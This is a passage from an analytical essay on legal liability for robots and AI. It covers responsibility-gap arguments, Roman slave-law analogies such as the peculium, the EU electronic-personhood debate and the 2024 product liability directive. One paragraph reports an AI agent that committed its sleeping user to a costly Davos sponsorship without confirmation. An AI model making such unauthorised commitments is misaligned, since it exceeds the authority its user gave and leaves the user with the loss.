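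However, an instrument needs a user, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that the instrumental theory cannot apply to an AI system with no human operator. It adds that a system without an identifiable owner might keep running for a long time. The partnership view has the same limit, and Nyholm concedes that a military robot that appeared on a battlefield from nowhere might create a real responsibility gap. The problem is more realistic for software than for robots, because someone has to charge and repair a robot. If a robot were abandoned, its last owner could be to blame, as with a stray dog.

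### Do the two views blame different people?

In Nyholm's own examples, the driver who keeps watch, the company that provides updates and the bank robber are responsible whether the robot is a partner or an instrument. Köhler remarks that Nyholm's questions about who is in charge are just what one would ask about an instrument. The choice between the two views does not change who is responsible for the accidents in China either. When a shop in Wuhan apparently let a child steer a robot dog into a toddler, the shop's fault did not depend on whether the child was directing a partner or using a tool.

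Partnership can make a difference when a lawyer turns it into a rule of liability. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses an earlier and longer list of Bratman's conditions to analyze harm from AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks over many steps. Yao argues that people treat these programs as partners, but does not claim that they really are. Yao also argues that the missing condition helps to show where a task went wrong.

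A user who controls every step is using a tool, and ordinary product liability applies. A user who sets only the goal resembles a client who hires an independent contractor, and clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods. Yao would therefore often hold the developer or the company that deployed the agent liable. If the agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao compares it to an employee who leaves work to pursue private business, and the developer would be strictly liable.

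Yao applies this to a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under Yao's approach, the developer may be liable if the agent could make such a commitment without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. The man would share the fault if he had knowingly given it blanket authority to sign contracts. Under Köhler's approach, the man's own conduct would matter too, since he let a device that could make deals run overnight, and so would what its maker had told him about it.

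The two approaches could easily divide the loss in the same way, but they differ over whose conduct needs explaining first, which matters when evidence is scarce. For robots, the contractor comparison seems too generous to the user. A warehouse company that tells a robot to clear an aisle and lets it choose the route still decides who else is in the aisle and whether anyone is watching. The robot also cannot be sued, as a human contractor can. Yao addresses this by holding the developer liable, but the warehouse may have done more than the developer to cause the injury. A California law, AB 316, bars both developers and users from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a complete defense but, as Yao notes, does not say how to divide the blame between them.

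### A user who cannot judge the risk

Köhler replies to Matthias and Sparrow that people can be responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable instrument. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but it cannot hurt anyone. Sending out an armed robot that nobody can predict is reckless, so whoever sends it is responsible for what it does. Most robots are more like a well-trained attack dog, which is reliable but still has some chance of causing harm. A user who knowingly accepts that risk may be responsible for any resulting harm, depending on how likely and how serious it was.

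This works well for a manufacturer, which can test the robot for months, but less well for a restaurant owner who has to take the seller's word for what a delivery robot will do. Köhler says that users have a duty to find out about the risks, and that they can assess an AI's risks better than an animal's. The claim about animals is doubtful. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years, a police handler trains with his own dog, and many dogs growl before they bite. A robot may give no warning, and a software update can change its behavior overnight.

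If the restaurant owner asked sensible questions and the seller falsely reassured her, she did not choose to take on the robot's real risk. By Köhler's own rules, the seller is then responsible for failing to inform her. His answer still holds, but it puts much more of the responsibility on makers and sellers than the phrase "using an instrument" suggests.

Refusing to use an instrument is sometimes worse than using it. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this also made it give more false alarms. A clinic is right to use it even though it knows that the false alarms will frighten some healthy patients. The clinic can be asked to justify that choice, and it has a good justification.

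The comparison with children is less helpful than both sides assume. Nyholm uses the bank robbery to show that an adult answers for a child's acts. Sparrow uses child soldiers to show the opposite, since they act for themselves, their commanders do not fully control them, and no one can properly answer for the civilians they kill. Köhler's reasoning favors Nyholm, because giving a child a gun is reckless whatever the child then does. For the same reason, neither example helps much in judging who is responsible for a carefully tested robot. A closer parallel is the child raking leaves who swings the rake and hits a passerby, where the parent is to blame only if she should have foreseen it.

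### An accident or a gap?

Köhler calls harm an accident, and denies that there is any responsibility gap, when the risk was low and everyone took proper care. Matthias accepts that such accidents exist. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, because the view is bad and radio signals take 20 minutes, he says that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. It is not obvious why losing a learning vehicle in the same conditions should be different. Matthias seems to treat it differently because such cases are becoming common as machines take over more tasks. Sparrow distinguishes more clearly between isolated accidents, which he considers regrettable and inevitable, and the use of a weapon that typically leaves no one responsible for the deaths it causes, which he considers wrong.

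The number of uses matters. Suppose a delivery robot has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone on each trip, and nobody knows how to reduce that risk. A restaurant that makes 10,000 trips a year can expect one injury in a century, and may fairly call it an accident. A company that makes 10 million trips a year can expect about ten injuries every year, so it knows that people will be hurt even though it cannot predict who.

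Matthias rejects statistics as an answer because knowing how well 97 percent of elevators perform does not rule out an error. That is true, but a company can be responsible for a risk without knowing in advance who will be hurt. The delivery company has to justify running the fleet at all. If human couriers would have injured thirty people on the same trips, it has a good case, and the ten injuries are accidents for which nobody deserves punishment. The company should still compensate the ten people, because it profits from the trips that hurt them.

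### Several people and no joint plan

Roos de Jong, replying to Nyholm, agrees that automated cars do not act independently of people, but objects that the answer to each of Nyholm's questions may be a different person. One person may be able to stop the car, while another updates it and a third is best placed to observe it. Nyholm finds it very hard to divide responsibility between an owner who sends the car to the grocery store and a company that determines how it gets there. De Jong describes these as two separate collaborations with one car. The owner and the company share no plan, so they are not jointly responsible as a team would be. She concludes that a gap in responsibility can remain even after everyone involved has been identified, because it is unclear how to divide the blame and whether the shares add up to what the harm deserves.

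One remedy would be to make a company's senior managers answer for its robots as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher warns that this can punish people unfairly. The Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. De Jong adds that many firms may contribute parts and software to one car, with no one in command of them all.

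Her objection weakens the partnership view more than the instrument view. The lack of a joint plan would be a serious problem if responsibility came from collaborating. But if it comes from the duties of each role, an owner who fails to maintain the car and a company that fails to test it can each be responsible without a joint plan. Where their real shares are unclear, the equal shares of China's Article 1172 are a tolerable way to divide compensation, but no one should go to prison for an equal share of an unproven fault, so de Jong's point about punishment still holds.

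Some definitions of responsibility make the problem look worse than it is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) examines the common principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it by acting differently. In its example of two polluting factories, three of the four combinations of choices break the rule against pollution without making either factory responsible. A similar case could arise if a robot crashed after its maker released a faulty update and its owner neglected the brakes, and either failure alone would have caused the crash. Neither party could have prevented the crash alone, so under the principle neither is responsible. Since both were careless, this is a reason to doubt the principle.

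Other scholars do not try to assign responsibility to separate people. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) argue that responsibility arises within a whole network and that no single member can fully assume it. They describe a boy who washes his hands compulsively and is offered a wristband that senses stress from his skin and heartbeat. The band gives a gentle impulse to signal when he should use the techniques he has learned in therapy. What he does next depends on the band, its programmers, his therapists and his family, which Kropp and Renner call co-agency.

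Kropp and Renner's account is a good guide to preventing harm, because it directs attention to how the parts of a treatment affect each other. It is less useful to an injured patient, who cannot sue a network. They also concede that people, never the AI system itself, authorize the system's introduction. A court could start from that decision and ask who made it and what they had checked.

### What ordinary people count as control

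The public may not distinguish between kinds of human control as carefully as philosophers and regulators do. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with 780 participants in total. Participants read about a hospital patient who died after an AI system wrongly gave them low priority. They then rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

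In the first experiment, the nurse either had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants rated the people involved almost identically in the first two versions. Their ratings changed sharply when the nurse had no control, and hers changed the most. The system's rating was effectively the same in all three versions.

The second experiment also varied whether the system responded reliably to the reasons people consider morally decisive, and whether at least one person understood its abilities and limits. When these conditions were not met, participants assigned more responsibility to the IT staff and the board, but no less to the nurse. The shift was small and explained roughly 2 to 3 percent of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained.

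These participants could hold the board more responsible without excusing the nurse. Unlike de Jong, who worries about the shares adding up, they did not treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided. Their judgment is reasonable if the nurse was careless, but harsh if the bad design kept her from noticing the error. The study concerned hospital software, and people may judge a robot's supervisor differently. If they do not, a company that admits its robot was badly designed will add to its own blame without doing much to clear the employee who was watching the robot.

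## Roman slave law as a model for robots

Software agents can already commit their users to deals, and a robot that ordered its own spare parts would do the same. A police dog can bite the wrong person but cannot make a contract, so some lawyers have looked for a precedent in Roman law, which had to deal with intelligent actors who were legally things. Roman slaves ran shops, ships and banks for their masters.

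Tablets from a finance firm's archive at Puteoli, near Naples, record the dealings of one of these slaves, Hesicus. He lent 10,000 sesterces to a grain dealer on behalf of his absent master. A few days later he lent another 3,000, secured on wheat from Alexandria, and then rented the warehouse space that held the wheat. The other party to the lease was also a slave. *Serviles personae in Roman Law* (Pelloso, 2018) describes these tablets and one from London, in which a slave owned by one of the emperor's slaves buys a girl called Fortunata.

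Roman slavery was an atrocity. *Back to (for) the Future* (Deibel, 2021) acknowledges that most slaves suffered inhuman treatment, including beatings, sexual exploitation and torture. The lawyers who propose Roman rules for machines do not defend any of this and want to borrow only the accounting rules that determined who paid a slave's debts.

### How Roman law made masters pay

In early Roman law, a contract bound only the people who made it. Whatever a slave gained belonged to his master at once, but the slave's debts did not bind the master. Creditors had little use for a claim against the slave either, because a slave owned nothing and could not appear in court. According to Heine and Quintavalla's *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (2023), this suited masters until outsiders became reluctant to deal with their slaves. In response, the praetors, the magistrates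 in charge of litigation, gradually created a set of legal actions against the master.

The most famous of these actions relied on the peculium, a fund that the master let the slave manage. It could include money, land and even other slaves. The master still owned the fund, but a creditor could sue him for the slave's debts up to the fund's value, even if the master had forbidden the deal. The master first deducted whatever the slave owed him. If the fund held 50,000 sesterces and the slave owed his master 12,000, a creditor could recover at most 38,000.

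Two other rules stopped masters from exploiting this limit. If a slave bought timber on credit and the master used it to repair his own house, the seller could claim the value of that benefit even if it exceeded the fund. And a master who knew that his slave was trading with the fund's stock lost his right to deduct his own claims first. If the stock was worth 30,000 and the slave owed 20,000 to his master and 40,000 to a supplier, the supplier would ordinarily get 10,000. If the master had known about the trading, he and the supplier would each get half of what they were owed, so the supplier would get 20,000.

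The master owed the whole debt, however, if he had ordered the deal, or if he had appointed the slave to manage a business or captain a ship and the deal fell within the terms of the appointment. For example, if a slave was appointed to run an oil shop, his master owed the full price of any oil the slave bought for the shop, but not the full price of a racehorse.

All these actions concerned contracts. If a slave stole or damaged something, the master had to either pay for the wrong or hand the slave over to the victim, a rule known as noxal liability. The master could therefore never lose more than the slave was worth. The liability followed a slave to a new owner, so anyone selling a slave in the marketplace had to disclose it.

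### The digital peculium

Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer and former software developer, proposed a modern version in SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008). The owner of a program that buys and sells online could register it and give it a ring-fenced fund, guaranteed by a bank or insurer. If the program ran up debts, creditors could claim against the fund but not against the rest of the owner's property. An owner who did not register the program would probably be strictly liable for everything it did.

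The register would list the owner, the size of the fund and any debts that might still fall due. A supplier could therefore check whether the program's fund could cover a new debt, which was hard for a Roman dealing with a slave. Katz admits that the list of possible debts is the hardest part, because someone would have to update it after every transaction. He suggests removing an entry when the time for making claims runs out, or when both sides confirm they are satisfied.

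The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo later applied the idea to advanced robots and called it a "digital peculium." Izumo, in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, compares the Roman fund with possible rules for an autonomous taxi. Izumo favors the digital peculium mainly because a robot could have a fund without being a legal person, so lawmakers would not need anything like the European Parliament's electronic person. Izumo calls it a "chrysalis" institution, to be used until robots are autonomous in the full sense.

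The money in a robot's fund would still belong to the owner, but the law would reserve it for the robot's creditors.

### Two accidents and a fund of 50,000 euros

Suppose a company sets up a fund of 50,000 euros for a delivery robot worth 10,000 euros. The robot rolls into a display of televisions and causes 20,000 euros of damage. Some months later, it breaks a water pipe and floods another shop, causing 80,000 euros of damage. The table covers the case where the company is liable for both accidents and can afford to pay.

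| Rule | First shop's unpaid loss | Second shop's unpaid loss | Cost to the robot's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability capped at the fund, which nobody refills | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Liability capped at the fund, refilled after the first accident | 0 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Full liability, as for an ordered deal or an appointed manager | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Noxal liability, with the owner handing over the robot each time and buying another | 10,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 |
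| Compulsory insurance covering up to 1 million euros | 0 | 0 | The premiums |
| A limited company that owns only the robot and 50,000 euros | 0 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

With the unrefilled fund, the second shop loses 20,000 euros more because of an accident in someone else's shop. A duty to refill the fund would remove that unfairness, but the second shop would still bear 30,000 euros of a loss it did nothing to cause. The limited company pays slightly more than the fund because its creditors can also sell the robot.

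Roman law would not have capped the owner's liability at the fund in this example. The peculium covered debts from contracts, and the broken televisions and the flood would have fallen under noxal liability instead. Even for contracts, a master who put a slave in charge of a business owed its debts in full, and a delivery company that sends a robot on its rounds does something very similar. Heine and Quintavalla draw this parallel and suggest that a robot's owner could be accountable for the tasks the robot is supposed to perform in the business, while liability for anything else might shift to the producer or programmer. Noxal liability and the rule on business debts are less famous than the peculium, and they favor the people a robot deals with over its owner.

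A cap is also easier to justify for contracts than for accidents. A supplier can look up the fund and then charge more or refuse the deal, but the owner of the flooded shop never agreed to deal with the robot. Katz partly recognizes this problem. He would lift the cap for fraud, and for dangerous goods that kill or injure someone, but he leaves most questions about harm outside his proposal. His exceptions would not help the shop owner, and they might not help a pedestrian the robot ran over, because the robot was not supplying her with anything.

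### What a cap does to incentives

Heine and Quintavalla argue that lawmakers who begin with the owner's interests will choose limited liability, because it lets owners try out new machines without risking bankruptcy. Those who begin with outsiders' interests will choose full liability and allow a cap only once the need for innovation becomes strong enough. Most historians think Rome introduced the actions limiting the master's liability last, but Luuk de Ligt has suggested that they came before the actions imposing full liability. Heine and Quintavalla concede that the evidence cannot settle this. They recommend that several liability rules coexist for AI, as they did in Rome, and consider it reasonable to start with limited liability.

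Starting that way gives owners less reason to be careful, because their liability is capped. Suppose a better sensor costs 600 euros a year and reduces the annual chance of an 80,000-euro accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Under full liability, the sensor saves the owner an average of 800 euros a year in damages, so it is worth buying. If liability is capped at 50,000 euros, it saves only 500, which is less than its price. The owner gains even less from making the robot safer once it has done damage, because each payout shrinks the fund. After the first accident, when only 30,000 euros remain, the sensor saves 300 euros a year.

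Heine and Quintavalla reply that rules which merely suppress AI's commercial activity would lose much of its benefit. A small restaurant might well refuse to use a delivery robot if one flood could ruin the business. But insurance would remove that fear too, and also compensate the shop next door.

### The fund, insurance and the limited company

A separate fund for each robot is an expensive way to prepare for rare accidents. At 50,000 euros per robot, a fleet of 1,000 would tie up 50 million euros, and no single fund could pay for the flood. If the fleet caused ten accidents a year costing 50,000 euros on average, an insurer would need only 500 euros per robot each year, plus its own costs, and could pay an 80,000-euro claim in full.

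A fund is more useful where insurers have too little experience to set a price, as with robots in China. It can also pay ordinary trade debts, which liability insurance normally does not cover. Katz expects the fund to turn partly into insurance over time. The guarantor would first demand a deposit of the whole amount, then accept a smaller deposit and an annual fee once it understood the risk. Heine and Quintavalla would allow liability insurance alongside the fund, to compensate for harm that does not arise from a contract.

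An owner who wants a cap on liability can usually get one by forming a limited company to own the robot. Katz's scheme would be simpler, with no separate accounts, shareholders or rules on corporate governance. Some of those requirements protect creditors, though, because accounts let them see whether a company can pay. The fund would instead offer a guaranteed sum, so a supplier could rely on the amount in the register, whereas a company may have spent its capital long before anyone sues it.

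### What Bryson meant by "slaves"

The best-known text linking robots with slavery, *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010), does not propose any of these rules. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who also worked on the British Principles of Robotics, wrote it as a chapter for a book on artificial companions. By "slaves" she means "servants you own," not people you own. In her view, having servants is useful as long as nobody is dehumanized, a robot can be a servant without being a person, and it would be wrong to let people think otherwise.

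Her main concern is that treating robots as persons lets humans evade responsibility. As in the Principles, she wants responsibility to stay with the people who make and operate robots. She gives the example of an unstaffed railway station, which works well until, early one Sunday morning, a train fails to stop and nobody is there to apologize or find a taxi for passengers with a flight to catch.

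Bryson also thinks that manufacturers must build robots to which their owners have no obligations. A robot should have a mass-produced body and a memory backed up elsewhere, so that no one would hesitate to save a human from a fire instead of the robot. The essay sets no cap on an owner's liability, which makes it much closer to the Roman rule for appointed managers than to the peculium.

Bryson later regretted the essay's title because, as she told Molinsky in the podcast episode *The Robot Uprising*, the word "slave" cannot be freed from its human history. She told Communications of the ACM that she had chosen the word to mean servants whom people buy and sell. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) describes the essay as early work but keeps its conclusion. She warns that anything people can manufacture and copy quickly would become "just a vector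 of power for capital" if given responsibility.

Her warning is about legal personhood, but it also applies to a digital peculium. A Roman master had to find, buy and trust each slave he put in business, whereas a robot company could register 10,000 identical machines in an afternoon and get a separate cap on its liability for each one.

### Gunkel's objection

The philosopher David Gunkel rejects this approach in his book *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), calling it "Slavery 2.0." Robots that talk and act socially do not fit well into the usual division between persons and things. A status modeled on the Roman slave, who was partly both, might accommodate them, but Gunkel thinks it creates worse problems than it solves. He argues that it treats one culture's history of mastery as a model for everyone and so risks repeating the injuries of colonialism.

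This objection is strongest against laws that would create a class of servile half-persons. If a future robot deserved moral concern, such a law would already provide a legal status that denied it that concern. Bryson answers that nobody should build such a robot, but this works only if manufacturers agree and can tell when they are about to build one. The objection is much weaker against setting aside a bank deposit to cover accidents. Bryson's robots would not be half-persons either, so Gunkel's complaint applies mainly to her essay's vocabulary.

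### What the analogy leaves out

Roman slaves were human beings, and Pelloso points out that Roman lawyers classed them as persons as well as things. Under a law on wrongful damage from the third century BC, someone who killed another man's slave had to pay the owner the slave's highest value in the past year, and the same rule applied to four-footed animals. Yet the same legal system let a slave negotiate a loan.

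Roman masters gave slaves a fund to manage, called a peculium, and fathers gave the same kind of fund to their sons. The sons were free citizens but could own nothing while they remained under their father's power, and this was true even of a son who was consul, the highest magistrate of the Republic. The peculium therefore did not depend on the slave's status as a thing. It was a way of managing dependents within a household, and Pelloso regards it as a private fund more than a means of structuring liability. It is a weak precedent for machines because the dependents who managed these funds all had minds.

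It also gave the slave a reason to do well, because a slave who traded carefully could build up his fund and often used it to buy his freedom. Heine and Quintavalla accept that no such incentive would work on an AI system. A robot's owner's liability for debts would be capped, as a Roman master's was, but the owner would not gain a manager who wanted the business to succeed.

Pelloso's claim that slaves generally seem to have accepted the system is less persuasive. The commercial tablets he cites come from slaves whom masters trusted with money, so they are weak evidence about those who worked the fields. The revolt led by Spartacus in 73 BC, which took two years to suppress, also counts against the claim.

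Pagallo is associated with the digital peculium, but he recommends caution. In an early paper that discusses Katz's proposal, he writes that robotics experts have oversimplified Roman law and that the comparison encourages people to think of robots in human terms. He still finds the comparison useful for one purpose, thinking about liability for someone else's behavior. An employer's liability for its workers serves the same purpose without reference to slavery.

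In a 2018 letter to *Nature*, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo argued that the Romans would have denied robots legal personhood, because making slaves legal persons would have relieved their masters of responsibility. This is a good argument against electronic persons. However, the peculium relieved masters of part of their responsibility even though slaves were not legal persons, so denying robots personhood does not guarantee that their owners will pay.

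### Whether the accounting can be separated from slavery

A fund for a robot's debts, like the Roman peculium, can exist without anything resembling slavery, since a bank can hold 50,000 euros against those debts. Noxal liability changes even more when applied to machines. Surrendering a robot to the person it has harmed is an ordinary transfer of property, without the cruelty of handing over a human being. It is also nearly useless to a shopkeeper with a flooded floor who needs 80,000 euros and has no use for a delivery robot.

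The reasons for the rules are harder to apply to robots. Heine and Quintavalla explain that a master could not reasonably supervise every decision of a slave who ran a business, which made it easier to defend some limit on the master's liability for the slave's debts. A company that owns a robot has more control in advance, because it chooses the machine, decides where the machine may go, and can demand test results from the manufacturer that designed the robot's behavior.

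The Roman rules also balanced the interests of masters and creditors, without giving the slave who did the work any say. Replacing the slave with a machine removes the cruelty, but the cap still benefits the owner at the expense of whoever suffers the loss. Deibel, who does not present the Roman remedies as solutions, thinks that rules for AI should balance its benefits and risks sector by sector. Lawmakers could require a deposit or insurance for delivery robots without relying on Roman law. If they also wanted to cap the owner's liability, they would have to justify making the flooded shop pay for damage above the cap.

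## The European Union: electronic persons proposed, product liability adopted

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering legal personhood for robots, so that a robot would own the money set aside to compensate its victims, and victims would sue the robot. That money can also be held in the owner's name, without making the robot a legal person. The European Union did not take up the suggestion, and in 2024 it adopted a law under which victims sue the companies that make and sell the robot.

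### From the 2016 draft to the 2017 resolution

Only the European Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind, but Parliament can ask it to. Mady Delvaux, a member of Parliament from Luxembourg, wrote the first draft of such a request in May 2016. Her draft, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), was mainly about compensating people harmed by robots. Under existing law, a person was liable if they could have foreseen and avoided the robot's behavior, and the maker was liable if the victim could prove a defect. A robot that learned from its own experience might injure someone when neither condition was met.

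Delvaux asked the Commission to study several remedies. Makers or owners could be required to take out insurance, as car owners are, and a fund could cover uninsured accidents. Each robot could have a number in an EU register, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund. The last remedy was a new legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations," including a duty to pay for damage.

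German robot makers were unenthusiastic. Patrick Schwarzkopf of the engineering association VDMA said that a legal framework with electronic persons could happen "in 50 years but not in 10 years," according to Fortune (2016). He also thought such a framework would be very bureaucratic.

In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a milder text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. It treated electronic personality as something to consider "in the long run" and dropped the reference to specific rights, but kept the idea of a status for "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause." Parliament also stated that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human.

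A less noticed but more important change concerned responsibility. Under the 2016 draft, other parties would be less responsible the more autonomous a robot was, whereas under the 2017 text, greater autonomy meant greater responsibility for whoever trained the robot. Parliament also removed a plan to let a robot's fund receive investments and payments for the robot's work. The deletion was careless. In the adopted sentence, the fund should "not only" guarantee compensation, but no second purpose follows.

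### The case for an electronic person

Suppose a delivery robot runs over a pedestrian's foot. One company built its body, another wrote its software, a third supplied its maps, and its owner has gone bankrupt. Under ordinary rules, the pedestrian has to find out what went wrong before she knows whom to sue. If the robot were an electronic person with enough money in its fund, she could sue the robot, show that it had injured her, and collect compensation. The companies could argue afterwards about who should refill the fund.

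Companies already simplify claims in this way, since a passenger hurt by a bus company's bad brakes does not have to identify the manager who postponed the repair. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) compares the proposed status to a company's, with certain legal rights and duties but no human rights. Parliament saw another gap in the law where a machine chooses a trading partner and negotiates a contract, and the status might also have clarified who is bound by that contract.

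However, nearly all of the pedestrian's advantage comes from the fund. Throughout the EU, someone hit by a car can claim directly from the car's insurer, even though the car is not a legal person. The insurance, the fund and the register in Parliament's list would all work without making robots electronic persons.

### The open letter of 2018

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, organized an open letter to the Commission against legal personality for robots. She had reviewed the 2016 draft in a study for the European Parliament, *European civil law rules in robotics*. In her appeal for signatures, *AI and Robotics* (Nevejans, 2018), she warned that the Commission might include legal personality in the AI strategy it was then drafting. *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (Delcker, 2018) reported 156 signatories from 14 countries in April 2018, and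 *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018) reported 257 by June 8.

The signatories rejected the premise that nobody could establish who was liable for a self-learning robot. They thought Parliament had overestimated real robots, partly under the influence of science fiction. They also argued that no existing legal status would suit a robot. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces their reasoning in translation:

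- A robot with the status of a human would gain rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, in conflict with human rights.
- A company has humans behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
- A trust needs a human trustee, so someone would still have to manage the robot's affairs.

The letter called the plan "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic," in the English wording quoted by Euronews (2018). Delvaux answered that Parliament had never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the consequences of a legal status. She preferred to hold responsible whoever was best placed to prevent the risk, according to Hansens in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*.

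Delvaux was right that robots could have legal status without human rights. Companies own property and go to court without being citizens, and lawmakers could have given robots an equally narrow status. The objection that companies, unlike robots, have people to represent them is stronger. Lawmakers could answer it by requiring each robot to have a human representative, but the result would be much like a limited company that owns one robot, which anyone can already set up.

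The RENFORCE article, by a legal scholar who signed the letter, adds two practical difficulties. The EU's power to create such a status was doubtful, since this would mean an entirely new body of civil law. It was also unclear which robots would qualify. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions independently of external control. On a loose reading, even the Game of Life, a simulation in which squares on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, takes decisions. A vague boundary would lead to expensive disputes if it determined whether a victim had to sue the robot or its maker.

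### People hiding behind a robot

Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raise a different objection in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make robots legal persons but argue that it should not, because people would use robots to shield themselves from liability, and an injured person would have no effective way to hold the robot to account.

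One of their precedents is the International Tin Council, a body through which governments supported the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing large sums to banks and metal traders. The English courts held that the Council was a separate legal person and that its member states did not have to pay its debts, so the creditors had a valid claim against a body with no money left.

A robot company could deliberately limit what victims can recover by registering each robot as an electronic person with only 5,000 euros. If one caused an injury costing 80,000 euros, the victim would bear 75,000 euros of the loss. Fining or dissolving the robot would not deter it, and its maker could register a replacement the same day.

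Defenders of electronic personality can reply that the law could require each robot to carry enough insurance and could leave its maker liable for the rest. Both safeguards would work, but the robot's personality adds very little once its maker is liable. Parliament's own texts also partly support the objection. The 2016 draft would have limited claims for property damage to the robot's fund, much like the digital peculium. In its 2017 resolution, Parliament still asked the Commission to consider limited liability for companies and owners who paid into a fund, although it opposed restricting damages for injuries merely because a robot had caused them.

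### How the idea disappeared

The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 did not propose electronic persons, and in 2019 the Commission's expert group on liability and new technology advised against them. The group reasoned that the harm done by even fully autonomous technology generally comes from risks for which people or companies can be held responsible. Where it does not, the group thought it better to give people and companies new duties than to create a new kind of legal person. It also pointed out that an electronic person would need assets of its own, which would in effect cap what victims could recover.

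Parliament changed its position in October 2020. In a resolution on liability for AI, it stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, backed by compulsory insurance. Compensation would have been limited to 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for property damage. The Commission did not propose that rule either. In 2022 it proposed one directive on liability for defective products and another on fault-based liability, and only the first became law.

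### Software, updates and learning

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the 1985 product liability directive, on which Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based. The victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The new directive mainly changes what counts as a product, how long its maker remains responsible, and how a victim can prove the case.

Lawyers had long disputed whether software was a product under the 1985 rules. The new rules count it as one, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that develops a robot's AI is therefore a manufacturer, even if it has no part in building the robot itself.

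A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. Makers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defense when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that the cause was within their control. Control includes the ability to send updates, so the maker of a connected robot may remain responsible for its software for years.

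Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety. According to the explanatory paragraphs (recitals) that open the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a maker that designs a product capable of unexpected behavior should remain liable for the resulting harm. This largely answers Matthias's argument about the Mars vehicle, at least for compensation, since the maker cannot avoid paying simply because the robot taught itself the dangerous behavior.

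A maker is still not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. This defense is hard to prove because it depends on what anyone could have known. But the maker of a learning robot could argue that no test would have revealed what the robot would later learn. The victim could answer that the defect was allowing the robot to learn such things near people, and that this defect was discoverable. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments. Member states may also abolish the defense for certain products, so the outcome could vary by country.

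### Who can sue whom

Only human beings, or others who act for them or take over their claims, can claim under the Directive. They can recover for injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, for lost or corrupted private data, and for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. The shop that a robot flooded in the discussion of Roman law could not recover for its stock under the Directive and would need a claim under national law.

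The main defendant is the manufacturer, which includes any company that puts its own name on the product. The maker of a defective component is liable too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative, and if neither exists, the warehouse company that stores and ships the product. A shop becomes liable if it cannot name its supplier or another suitable defendant within a month of being asked. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of them.

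The Directive calls these companies "economic operators," a confusing term because the Directive does not cover operators in the ordinary sense. A restaurant that uses a delivery robot carelessly is not liable under the Directive unless it built the robot for its own use or altered it so heavily that it counts as a new manufacturer.

### Evidence and presumptions

A victim who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form, which is useful when the evidence is a large volume of sensor data.

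In certain situations, the court must then presume part of the victim's case.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
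| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. The first presumption goes further than the rule in the Chinese Supreme People's Court's Opinions, which allows but does not require a judge to draw a conclusion against a company that withholds its logs. The second gives safety law a role in compensation. If a driverless forklift lacked the alerts that the Machinery Regulation requires and then hit someone an alert would have protected, the court would presume that the forklift was defective.

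The last presumption matters most for learning robots, and its effect is the hardest to predict. The recitals indicate that a victim can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how an AI system works. But judges in 27 countries will have to decide how likely a defect must be, and they may disagree.

### When the rules apply

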